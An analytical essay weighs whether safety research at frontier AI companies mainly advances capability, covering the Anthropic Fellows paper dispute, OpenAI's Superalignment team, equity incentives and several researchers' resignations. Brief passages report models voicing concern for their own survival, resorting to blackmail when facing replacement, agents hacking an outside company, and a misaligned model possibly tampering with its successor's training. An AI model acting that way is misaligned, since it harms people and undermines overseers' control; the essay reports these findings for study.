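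The argument that others would have developed the method anyway helps Christiano less than it first seems to. If safety researchers brought the method forward by only three months, they did only three months' worth of harm by speeding up the industry, but they also get credit for only three months of its direct benefit to safety. The main remaining benefit is what they learned that product teams would not have, if it helped with later problems.

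This dispute is partly about history and partly about what reduces risk. Researchers could in principle estimate how much sooner ChatGPT appeared because of the early work and how much of the later investment depended on it, although nobody can observe what would have happened without it. On the question of risk, people who expect control of advanced AI to grow out of practice on present models will value that experience highly, while those who expect present methods to fail on much more capable systems will see mainly a better product. Christiano did not claim that all research on human feedback helps, and he warned against treating progress on the method as progress on alignment.

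### The dispute over the Anthropic Fellows Program

A smaller dispute raised the same problem for people choosing a job. Anthropic had introduced its Fellows Program for AI Safety Research as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months working full-time on safety research with the company's mentors. The program can also lead to permanent safety jobs there. In August 2025, while Anthropic was inviting applications for the next round, the researcher Joseph Miller wrote online that two papers from the previous round were not mainly about safety. He advised applicants to try to avoid such projects.

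*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema, Hägele and colleagues, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to work out an answer, and companies had found that more of it usually helps. The team built four kinds of task: simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, predictions from data containing misleading patterns, logic puzzles with many constraints, and questions about risks from advanced AI.

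Longer reasoning made Claude models more likely to be distracted by the irrelevant details. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. On the questions about AI risk, one Claude model expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned for longer. Miller accepted that this last part concerned safety but pointed out that most of the paper did not.

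His case against the other paper was stronger. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, presented a way to train a language model without any human labels. The usual approach is to have people mark answers as right or wrong and train the model on those marks. The new algorithm makes its own marks. It looks for a set that is logically consistent and in which the model can predict each mark from all the others. In simplified form, it tries to maximise

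*α × (how well the model predicts each label from the rest) − (number of contradictions)*

where *α* sets the relative importance of the two parts. The search starts from a few random labels, adds and revises labels one at a time, and usually keeps the changes that raise the total. If the model has a clear idea of which mathematical solutions are correct, for example, the labels should settle into a pattern that matches it.

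Wen and colleagues reported that this worked about as well as training on human labels when the task was to identify common misconceptions, check mathematics or judge helpfulness. They also used it to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. That assistant outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

Miller thought this was about as useful for capability as any research could be. Companies were already improving their models by rewarding them for good answers, and this method produced the rewards without people. The paper's abstract described the method as a way to improve the training of frontier models.

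He also rejected two arguments for counting it as safety research. One was that the method made models more truthful, helpful and harmless. Miller replied that the truthfulness results came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model knows the right answer, and that the helpfulness and harmlessness results came from Alpaca, a set of mostly innocuous requests such as designing a sudoku puzzle. A model can do well on Alpaca without having to refuse anything dangerous. Wen and colleagues' summary supports Miller on this point, since they describe the two tasks there as "common misconceptions" and "helpfulness".

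The other argument was that the paper contributed to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't reliably check. Miller objected that the method looks for answers that are consistent with each other, and that many different sets of values are consistent. If a model has equally clear representations of what is true and what flatters the user, labels based on either could be consistent and easy to predict, so the method might choose the flattering ones. Miller added that if this counted as safety research, so would almost any method that uses AI to train better AI.

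### What the replies disputed

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, did not try to refute Miller's description of the papers. He said he wouldn't mind if about one project in six turned out not to be mainly about safety and another one in six served both safety and capability. Research often departs from its original plan, and a few successes produce most of the value. The inverse-scaling paper continued work that had begun years earlier at the safety nonprofit FAR AI. Kwa asked whether fellows who spend months on such a project should publish nothing if their most interesting results turn out not to concern safety.

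That answer is good for work that changed direction but weaker for the elicitation paper, unless the paper's usefulness for training commercial models came as a surprise.

Kwa also estimated that the world invests about 30 times as much in capability as in safety, so the same contribution advances safety by a much larger proportion. If 100 people worked on safety and 3,000 on capability, a project worth one person-year to each would add 1% to a year of safety research and about 0.03% to a year of capability research. Kwa said he would feel differently during a ten-year pause in AI development, when a leak of useful methods would matter more. His argument is also weaker if a project produces something that companies can apply on a huge scale, since one good training method may be worth far more to them than the time it took to find.

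Kwa disagreed when someone called the program a central example of safety-washing. He counted at least four of the six projects as aimed at safety and put the true figure at around 5.25. Only two papers were contested in the exchange, so his higher figure implies a combined credit of 1.25 out of 2 for them. They would get little or none under Miller's description. The disagreement over the program's record therefore amounts to about one project in six, and counting projects this way gives a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery.

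Another participant set out the best case for the elicitation paper. People can label easy tasks reliably, but training on easy tasks may not be enough for a model to behave well on hard ones. Reliable labels for hard tasks are too expensive, and a model trained on cheap labels may learn to exploit the mistakes in them instead of doing what people want. A method that draws on the model's own understanding might avoid this. The participant thought the paper clearly counted as safety research but doubted two assumptions: that good behaviour is the most natural way for a model to extend what it learned from easy examples, and that the algorithm finds the most natural extension.

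Those assumptions can be tested by experiment. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, working through MATS and the same Anthropic fellowship, studied methods for getting accurate answers out of a model where direct human supervision is not available. They built datasets around three realistic difficulties for such methods and tested existing techniques and two new ideas. One idea was to combine several predictors. The other was to mix label-free training with *easy-to-hard generalization*, which trains a model on tasks people can check in the hope that it improves on tasks they can't. The new ideas sometimes did better, but no technique handled all three difficulties reliably.

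The follow-up partly supports both sides. Researchers concerned with safety did build on the disputed method, so it was more than a way to train better products. But by March 2026 they still couldn't rely on it in the situations that made it relevant to safety, whereas it had already produced a better chat assistant in the original paper. Any such method is hardest to apply when a model can predict what people want to hear and can also detect that it is false. Success on TruthfulQA provides little evidence about how a method would perform in that case.

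In a later, separate discussion, Wen, the original paper's first author, distinguished scalable oversight from elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it already knows. He said that elicitation with little or no supervision could work for systems beyond human ability. If the paper aimed at elicitation, Miller's second objection, that it doesn't solve oversight, is not enough to dismiss it. The distinction doesn't answer Miller's commercial objection, because customers also want models to use everything they know.

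Even if a method passed all of these experiments, some people would still doubt that it reduces risk. People often illustrate scalable oversight with an AI chief executive whose decisions no human could fully evaluate. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* asks whether such research is more like capability research, and says nobody should be aiming to build AI chief executives. Those who expect companies to build them anyway will want the best possible supervision ready in time, while those who hope to prevent them will see the same research as removing an obstacle. Benchmark results can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what people should try to build and what they can still stop.

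The factual disputes are narrower. They concern what Alpaca measures, how much of the inverse-scaling paper is about AI risk, whether the algorithm identifies truth or something else that is just as consistent, and how much companies gain from it. An applicant can check the first two by reading the papers. The other two need experiments, and companies hold most of the evidence on the last.

Part of the exchange was about motives. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, knew several of the people behind the papers and was confident that they cared about safety. He guessed that both papers did more good than harm. He suggested that Miller, if he disagreed, call them bad safety research instead of "safety-washing", which sounded like an attack on the researchers. Nanda later explained that he was vouching for the supervisors, since he wouldn't necessarily expect a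 junior fellow who wanted a job to stand up to an experienced mentor.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind a major forum for AI safety discussion, objected to treating suspicion as bad manners, though he had not examined the two papers and made no claim about their authors. He argued that people would naturally be wary of "cigarette safety" research at a tobacco company, and that AI companies have billions of dollars at stake. Without anyone plotting, a company's interests can shape which projects seem promising to researchers who sincerely believe in their work. Nanda thought that if researchers were knowingly misleading people, some would have resigned and said so. Habryka considered silence weak evidence, partly because some former employees had signed agreements not to criticise the company.

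The person who had raised safety-washing then made clear that the charge was not about anyone's intentions.

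## How people end up in work they did not come for

A researcher who wants to work on safety can end up improving a company's products even if nobody lied. Some people pick an employer they trust and take whatever job it has open. Others join a real safety team that later loses its budget. Still others realise they are in the wrong job but stay for the money.

To show that any of this diverted a particular person, we would need to know what drew them to the job, what work they did there and what they would have done instead. Public evidence rarely covers all three, even for people whose careers made the news.

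### When the employer has the safety label

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has promoted itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. That reputation extends to all its employees, including those who sell subscriptions and those who train the next model.

Anthropic's recruitment material does little to separate safety work from capability work. An advert for its safety fellowship describes the company's research as a continuation of what its staff did before the company existed. The examples include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and learning from human preferences, but also GPT-3 and "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Anthropic may sincerely regard all this as one project, but training GPT-3 was capability work, and an applicant who trusts the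 company has to notice the difference without help.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the public alarm of September 2026. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then, from earlier that year, at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). At first glance, Anthropic's reputation seems to have attracted a worried researcher who failed to notice that his work was making its models more powerful.

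But Coxon's belief that Anthropic was more cautious may not be why he joined, and he gave no reason for the move when he announced his resignation. He also knew what the job was. He called his work at both companies "pretraining research" in the announcement, and he did not accuse Anthropic of having presented it as anything else.

If Anthropic's reputation did influence Coxon, and he would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI, his move only took a capability researcher from one company to its rival. Whether that raised the risk depends on which company it is better to have in the lead. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) relays an interview in which Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and said he did not think it was cutting corners on safety. By his own account, then, the move may have helped a little. It would have caused a serious loss only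 if, with a better understanding of Anthropic, he would have gone into safety research or left the industry four months sooner.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left because of the competition between companies and because models were becoming harder to monitor. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. That is a reason to doubt the whole enterprise, and he would not have learned it from a more accurate job title.

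The clearest mislabeling in the story came from outside the company, when ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced Coxon as "a former safety researcher for Anthropic and OpenAI". Perhaps the reporter took the label from the subject of his warning, or from Anthropic's reputation. A student who read it could conclude that pretraining at Anthropic is a safety job.

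The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, graded AI companies in summer 2026. Gonzales reports that Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C, while both got a D+ for existential safety. The grades used evidence up to 3 June, before the summer's disclosures about models breaking into real systems. If the grades are roughly right, the two companies differ much less than a pretraining job differs from a job testing models for dangerous abilities, so applicants should spend most of their effort finding out about the job rather than the employer's reputation.

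People respond to the employer even when the job stays the same. In two field experiments published in 2016, Vanessa Burbano hired people for short jobs on online marketplaces and told a randomly chosen group about the employer's social responsibility. On average, that group was willing to work for less pay than the others. The message was about the employer rather than the task, so it is a fair model of a company-wide safety reputation.

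Burbano's study is a poor model of the stakes of a career because it involved only a few hours of online work. Burbano also measured how much pay people would give up, but people diverted at a frontier company usually give up none. To test for diversion, an experimenter would have to offer people different kinds of work and see whether an employer's stated commitment to a good cause led them to accept a task that did nothing for that cause.

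Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is an example of a well-informed choice that depended very little on how the work was labeled. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he came to lead a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) told readers that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the "constitution" that describes how it should behave. Customers also care about Claude's character, so people can argue over how far this work reduces risk. Either way, philanthropy lost an experienced researcher to a frontier company.

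### Offering safety applicants a different job

The evidence that companies steer applicants away from safety jobs is one sentence of hearsay. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that people who applied for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles. It doesn't name the companies, or say how often this happened or whether anyone accepted.

Companies plausibly steer rejected safety applicants toward other jobs, because any sensible recruiter would. A company might have two vacancies on its safety team, thirty for engineers who train models, and several hundred applicants for the safety jobs. Some of the people it rejects will be excellent programmers it has already interviewed, and it would be odd not to call them about the engineering jobs. The recruiter tells the applicant, who has perhaps spent a year on courses and fellowships, that the engineering team is a good way into safety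 work and that people move between teams all the time.

If the company describes the second job honestly, it has mislabeled nothing, and under a strict definition there is no diversion. The effect on risk may be just as bad. For example, using invented units of risk reduction per year, an applicant hopes for a safety job worth 10, has a nonprofit offer worth 4, and accepts a job training models worth −3. The choice lowers risk reduction by 4 − (−3) = 7 units a year, even though the applicant read an accurate title before signing. The safety vacancy caused this loss by bringing the applicant to the recruiter's attention.

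The verdict would change if the recruiter said that a transfer to the safety team usually takes a year, knowing that it almost never happens, because the applicant would have accepted on false information. If transfers are common, the company may be gaining future safety researchers who understand how it trains its models. A company could find out how common they are from its own records by counting how many safety applicants it redirected, how many accepted, and what they were doing two years later.

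80,000 Hours also warns employees to notice if their role changes after they start and no longer has the effect they wanted. This could be more common than redirection, because nobody has to make an offer. A team that has finished a safety project may spend a quarter helping with a product launch, then another, while its members keep the same job titles.

### Fellowships that recruit

Anthropic's fellowship selects the people a misleading label could harm most. In the advert for its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic looked for people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and would be interested in a full-time job at the company. It offered them $3,850 a week for four months, or about $66,000 in all, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend is more than three times what MATS pays its fellows in cash, though MATS also provides housing and meals.

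The fellowship works partly as a four-month job interview, since Anthropic gets to see how fellows work. Anthropic guarantees no one a job, but tells applicants that doing well may indicate that they would be a good fit. Fellows mostly use public models and outside computing services, so some of their projects could happen at a nonprofit with the same budget, though without Anthropic's mentors.

More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. If past cohorts include nearly all of the 200, that is about 70 people. The advert from the start of 2026 gave a figure of over 40%, but it counted offers, and some people turn offers down.

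Anthropic adds that it has helped "many more" fellows move into full-time safety work at other organisations. If that means more than it hired itself, over 70% of past fellows went into safety jobs. If it only means "others as well", the total could be much lower.

These numbers show recruitment, as expected from a programme openly meant to find future employees, but they don't show diversion. Anthropic decided which of its jobs to count as safety, and the dispute over two of the fellows' papers showed that outsiders would classify some of the work differently. The numbers also don't show where the same people would have gone without the fellowship. The field gains someone who would otherwise have gone to an ordinary software company, but METR loses anyone who would otherwise have joined it to test models for dangerous abilities, even if the Anthropic job is real safety work.

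Anthropic's examples of past projects are evidence against the idea that it uses the fellowship mainly to staff its products. Fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Another fellow found a method that quickly blocks whole classes of *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. It became a key part of the protections on models that Anthropic judged to need its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. Although a company picks its best examples for a recruitment page, a safety-motivated applicant could be glad to have done these projects, and over 65% of fellows have published something that outsiders can judge in the same way.

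### When a safety team loses its resources

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Researchers could take this as stronger evidence of commitment than the statements about safety they had heard before, because chips are expensive and every product team wants them.

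The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the same amount would be 2% of the total by the end. OpenAI reportedly never gave the team access to the promised computing power. In spring 2024 several senior members resigned, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours takes these events as a sign that OpenAI was investing less in safety than some of its public statements implied.

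OpenAI said it was integrating the group's work more deeply into its wider research. When Leike publicly criticised the company as he left, its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that it had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Spreading safety researchers through a company can be a good idea, because it puts them next to the people who train the models. It can also leave them with no budget and a manager who has a launch date to meet. To tell which happened at OpenAI, an outsider would need to know whether the researchers could still choose their own questions and get enough computing power to answer them.

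Were the people who joined in 2023 diverted? That depends on what OpenAI intended when it made the promise. Suppose the job was worth 10 units a year with the computing power and 4 without, and a researcher had another offer worth 7 (all invented). If a well-informed person would have given the promise a 60% chance, the job was worth

*0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6*

and joining was the right choice, however badly it turned out. If insiders already knew that the chance was only 30%, the job was worth

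*0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8*

and the researcher lost 7 − 5.8 = 1.2 units a year by believing the announcement. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure is closer. Applicants who treated the pledge as a costly commitment were counting a cost that OpenAI had not yet paid.

The team's work could reasonably be called safety work, so the researchers were not in mislabeled jobs while the team existed. If the reports are right, OpenAI diverted the computing power, and the researchers lost some of their time. Leike, one of the team's leaders, continued doing safety work at Anthropic, which lists him among the potential mentors for its fellows. The team's dissolution alone doesn't show what happened to the people who stayed at OpenAI. Some may have continued the same research under another manager, and some may have moved to products.

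People who leave a company over safety don't always leave capability work, either. The seven OpenAI employees who left in 2021, partly because of differences over safety, founded Anthropic. Whether this reduced the risk depends on whether the world needed a more careful frontier company or just got another competitor.

OpenAI reportedly closed another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. The small team's job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation and moved the members to other parts of the company. Despite its similar name, the team mainly did communication work, so its closing is much weaker evidence that OpenAI took people away from research on controlling advanced AI. A count of closed safety teams that gave the two cases equal weight would be misleading.

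### Pay and unvested equity

Someone who discovers that a job at a frontier company is not what they came for can resign, but leaving is expensive because these companies pay very well and often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years. 80,000 Hours writes that some people don't leave as soon as they think they should, which is why people call such pay "golden handcuffs", but it doesn't estimate how many people this affects.

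Part of the pay is *equity*, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's, once they have stayed long enough. At Anthropic, none of it vests until an employee has stayed six months. Coxon left after four, so he gave up all of his Anthropic equity, though he still has equity in OpenAI, as he told Mills. Leaving then was unusually expensive because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

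Coxon's resignation is therefore evidence that people can leave despite financial incentives to stay. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and Mills presumes that their stock had vested. They may have waited for the money, but they may also have taken years to change their minds or thought they were doing some good in the meantime.

Equity usually vests in installments, which makes it easy to justify waiting to leave. Suppose a hypothetical researcher has a $1.6 million grant that vests over four years, at $100,000 a quarter. After a year, $1.2 million is still unvested. If the researcher decides to leave halfway through a quarter, waiting six more weeks brings another $100,000, and by then the next payment is only three months away. If the job does nothing for safety and the best alternative would produce 10 units of safety benefit a year, each extra quarter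 loses 2.5 units.

But an employee who stayed for one more quarter and gave the proceeds to a promising safety project might well do more to reduce risk than one who left at once. A payment of $100,000 is about the size of a grant from the Transformative AI Fund, and Anthropic offers to match some donations of equity. This holds only if the employee really gives the money away and the job is useless rather than harmful. At a job worth −20 a year, the quarter would do 5 units of harm on top of the 2.5 units of good forgone, and the donation would have to make up for both. The argument is also suspiciously convenient, because it would apply equally well next quarter.

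Equity can also limit a researcher's alternatives. Governments and independent evaluators need staff whose judgement people will trust, and 80,000 Hours points out that they may worry about someone who still has a financial stake in a company they examine. So a researcher who spends a few years at a frontier company may find it harder to get some of the best risk-reducing jobs afterwards. Staying gradually becomes more attractive than leaving, although the researcher's work has not improved.

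Until May 2024, when it stopped after a public outcry, OpenAI also used equity to control what people said after they left. It gave departing employees a financial incentive to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreements existed. The agreements kept information from later applicants. For example, a researcher who had spent two years doing product work on a "safety" team could have left and been unable to tell anyone.

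### What colleagues believe

Some people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against working at frontier AI companies because newcomers may change their minds simply through the influence of the people around them. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies are themselves at least somewhat worried about the risks. It also acknowledges that colleagues may have good arguments, in which case changing one's mind is an improvement.

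Coxon's account suggests that employees' beliefs about competitors are the most likely to change. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. A new employee could thus remain as frightened of AI as on the first day and still come to accept a job making it more powerful, so asking employees how worried they are would not detect the change.

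Coxon told ABC News that people throughout the company talked about the big risks perhaps a couple of times a week, and more often in recent months, but didn't have enough time to think about them constantly. This is one person's account of two employers, one of which he knew for four months, and he had just resigned in protest. His account believably describes how people continue doing work that worries them, but it doesn't show that anyone moved from safety to capability work as a result.

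Some safety staff have stayed in their jobs while publicly voicing concern about the danger of AI. When Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, and the company's head of alignment science publicly supported him. Nolan reported that Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned about the danger and that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. That July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development.

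So working at a frontier company doesn't reliably make people complacent or afraid to speak. Marks and Coxon give similar explanations for why the companies keep building anyway, mainly commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. But Marks leads a safety team, where voicing worries about AI is close to being part of the job. Speaking up may be harder for people who train the models. Coxon used to train them, and he published his warning on the day he announced that he had quit.

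## The argument over taking safety jobs at frontier companies

Some jobs at frontier companies are safety work by almost any definition, probably including leading Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. People who worry about catastrophe still disagree about whether to take such jobs. The answer affects how much damage a misleading label can do. Suppose an applicant wanted to join a company's real safety team and ended up on its chatbot team. They lose a lot if the safety team makes a catastrophe less likely, but little if it only helps the company sell its models.

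### The case for joining

The first argument for taking these jobs is access. 80,000 Hours notes that a safety researcher at a frontier company may get stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than anyone outside. Someone who writes the rules for releasing models there can also talk to the people who will have to follow them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a technical reason why this matters. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its public release. By then a misaligned model could already have done damage inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the company's monitoring covered every place where it used the model. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could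 not have caught that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to work inside the companies, but that doesn't affect the reasoning.

A reader who replied to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* pointed out that a company may not tell even its own safety staff about all its capability work, so the engineers who train the models may have more chances to notice a danger. Access to a company's models matters more for some projects than for others. Someone who studies whether training rewards deception needs copies of the model from different stages of training, but Anthropic's own fellows mostly manage with public models.

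Safety staff may also change what a company does. 80,000 Hours thinks an employee can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller one, by raising concerns with colleagues, organising complaints or eventually resigning, but it considers this a bonus rather than a good main reason to take a job. A company can also influence its rivals. After Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, setting out which safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year.

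A company can also weaken such a policy when keeping it requires a large sacrifice, as Zarkesh (2026) complains in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026. By his account, Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually decided that pushing ahead was desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause its capability work unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took for the company to make any decision that risked leaving it behind.

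The same letter credits Anthropic with some expensive decisions, including recently delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. Outsiders can't tell how much the safety staff influenced the good decisions or how hard they fought the bad ones. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the resignation of David Robinson, who had been in charge of transparency for the company's safety team. He then argued in *The Atlantic* for running AI companies the way operators run nuclear plants. Presumably he went public because he couldn't bring about this change from inside the company.

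The last argument for taking these jobs is that some of the work lowers the risk whatever else the company does. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft helps even if their owner is very irresponsible, whereas a job in the communications department is good only if the company itself is good. Published alignment research has the same advantage, because rivals and academics can use it.

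*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* raises two objections to taking these jobs. Managers under competitive pressure can order researchers to do work they didn't agree to do, so a job that is safe to take today may not stay safe. And safety researchers may never catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. But if that is true, researchers at a nonprofit can't catch up either. The second objection is therefore a reason to slow AI down, but it doesn't help a safety researcher choose an employer.

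### The case against

Opponents of these jobs say that safety work makes models easier to ship, since the techniques for inspecting and aligning a model also help engineers turn it into a product. Whether this leads to earlier releases depends on how a company decides when to release. For example, if a company won't release a model until the estimated chance of a serious accident falls to 1%, and its safety team cuts the time this takes from six months to three (the numbers are invented), the model comes out three months sooner and is no safer than it would have been. If the company releases on a fixed date regardless of the estimate, the same team makes the model safer without speeding up its release.

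This complaint therefore applies best to companies that keep their safety promises. A critic who thinks companies ignore their own limits needs a different argument, such as that better-behaved models attract more customers and investment.

Bengio makes nearly the reverse complaint, that safety efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model and so don't slow the race enough. Both complaints could be right about different projects, if managers welcome safety work that helps a launch and neglect work that would delay one.

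Safety staff also lend a company credibility. The forum post argues that looking serious about safety helps companies lobby politicians, win customers and recruit idealistic people to build more powerful models. The reader who replied to it thought that refusing the job would change little, because the company would hire someone less qualified and continue safety-washing slightly less effectively. That is a fair answer for an unknown junior applicant, but a much weaker one for a prominent researcher whose move makes the news. Some employees also reduce their company's credibility, as Marks may have done by saying publicly that researchers had no reliable way to align its systems.

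Opponents also worry that a reputation for safety attracts more talent. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to do much the same job, Fortune (2024) saw this as a sign that a record on safety might become increasingly important in recruiting, alongside pay packages that reportedly reached $10 million. But Leike was already a safety researcher, as were several of the others who had left OpenAI. Their moves show that safety staff prefer an employer they trust, but not that anyone joined a capability team because of that reputation.

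Zarkesh is better evidence than Coxon, who never said why he moved to Anthropic. Zarkesh writes that he joined in large part because he believed its founders sincerely wanted people who understood the risks to be the ones building advanced AI. He then worked on reinforcement learning that trains models to operate computers, which is mainly capability work. As with Coxon, though, the loss to safety work depends on what he would have done otherwise, which is unknown.

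Finally, the job may change what people believe. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI, because its main excuse for pushing ahead is that it can't trust anyone else to lead. The better its employees think of competitors, the harder it is to justify their own work. He found this painful to consider while he worked there among smart, well-meaning people with the same biases, and says he saw how distorted his own reasoning had become only after he left.

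Bengio admits to something similar. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He was a university professor at the time, so people don't need a frontier company's salary to deceive themselves about AI. Zarkesh spent the three months after he quit in hundreds of conversations with safety advocates, journalists and employees of other companies. Both his old workplace and these new surroundings may have influenced him. His account is good evidence that workplaces shape beliefs, but it doesn't show which of his beliefs was right.

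### Why Carlsmith joined anyway

Carlsmith published his reasons for joining Anthropic in November 2025, just after his last day at Open Philanthropy. He was not confident that it was the best way for him to help, but he found it plausible enough to be worth trying. Designing Claude's character suited his background. He had also spent years writing about AI development from a distance and wanted to see it up close.

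Carlsmith gives some weight to an objection to the work itself, that rules for a model's character may matter little if the main danger is a model that ignores its rules. On this view, telling a model not to take over the world is easy, and getting it to obey is hard. Carlsmith replies that a model could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He adds that there are many possibilities between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience, and that the rules also affect what people seeking power can do with a model.

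He tentatively thought that Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier company can do things that others can't, such as study frightening behaviour in the newest models and share the results, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He also felt worse about the AI industry when he pictured it without Anthropic, but he recognised that this exercise requires picturing what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

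Carlsmith didn't think the answer settled whether he should work at Anthropic. Roughly speaking, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but a particular job can push in a better direction. He knew safety researchers at institutions he considered much worse than Anthropic and thought they were right to work there.

Some people argue that the priority is to restrain AI development, and that this work should be done outside the companies, which have every reason to resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint is extremely important. But he thought researchers also need to learn how to make powerful systems safe, since many plans for slowing down are meant to give them time to do that. Companies can also help with restraint by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation, although he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing so at great cost to its business.

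He accepted several objections as downsides of taking the job. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who care about safety, and they may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company. He mostly accepted that joining would make this worse. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI in his own name but would need its approval for public writing about his work there. That is generous by company standards, but the approval requirement covers the subject outsiders would most like him to write about. He also meant to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see his equity lose its value.

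Carlsmith didn't want to seem to endorse Anthropic too strongly, so he wrote that the technology it builds has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for building AI systems far smarter than people, and that the best available plan was to get lucky or have less powerful AI systems solve the problem in time. He also wrote that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to try building such systems.

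A reader of the essay said it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith just weighed the objections differently. Most of what he concedes is about Anthropic or the industry, and someone could believe all of it and still think that one job there lowers the risk. The treaty suggestion is harder to answer because it concerns what else he could have done. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but that he wouldn't go into the details. Readers can therefore examine almost every part of his decision except that comparison, which determines whether taking the job was a gain or a loss.

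### Bengio's appeal and Benton's move

In October 2026, Bengio asked the researchers he had trained, and those who had learned from his work, to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards catastrophe. He granted that those who stay at the companies have far more information and resources than the public, and can do good with them. But he rejected the usual reasons for racing, namely that China must not get there first and that each American company thinks only it would use the technology morally. He also didn't expect governments to regulate in time.

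That pessimism can also be a reason to stay. If neither regulation nor restraint is coming soon, today's companies will build the next few models, and the safety of those models will depend on whoever still works there. The effect of resigning also depends on the job. A company that loses someone who trains larger models probably builds them a little more slowly, while one that loses someone who tests them for dangerous abilities may build them just as fast and know less about them. Bengio's moral argument, that people should not take part in something so dangerous, applies to both employees, but if they decided by the effect on risk, the first might leave and the second might stay.

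Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He told his readers that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. He was open about all this, and LawZero has no shareholders. Still, founders tend to think highly of their own projects. An engineer considering LawZero should ask the same questions about it as about Anthropic, including whether an AI built to be safe could help other people build more powerful ones.

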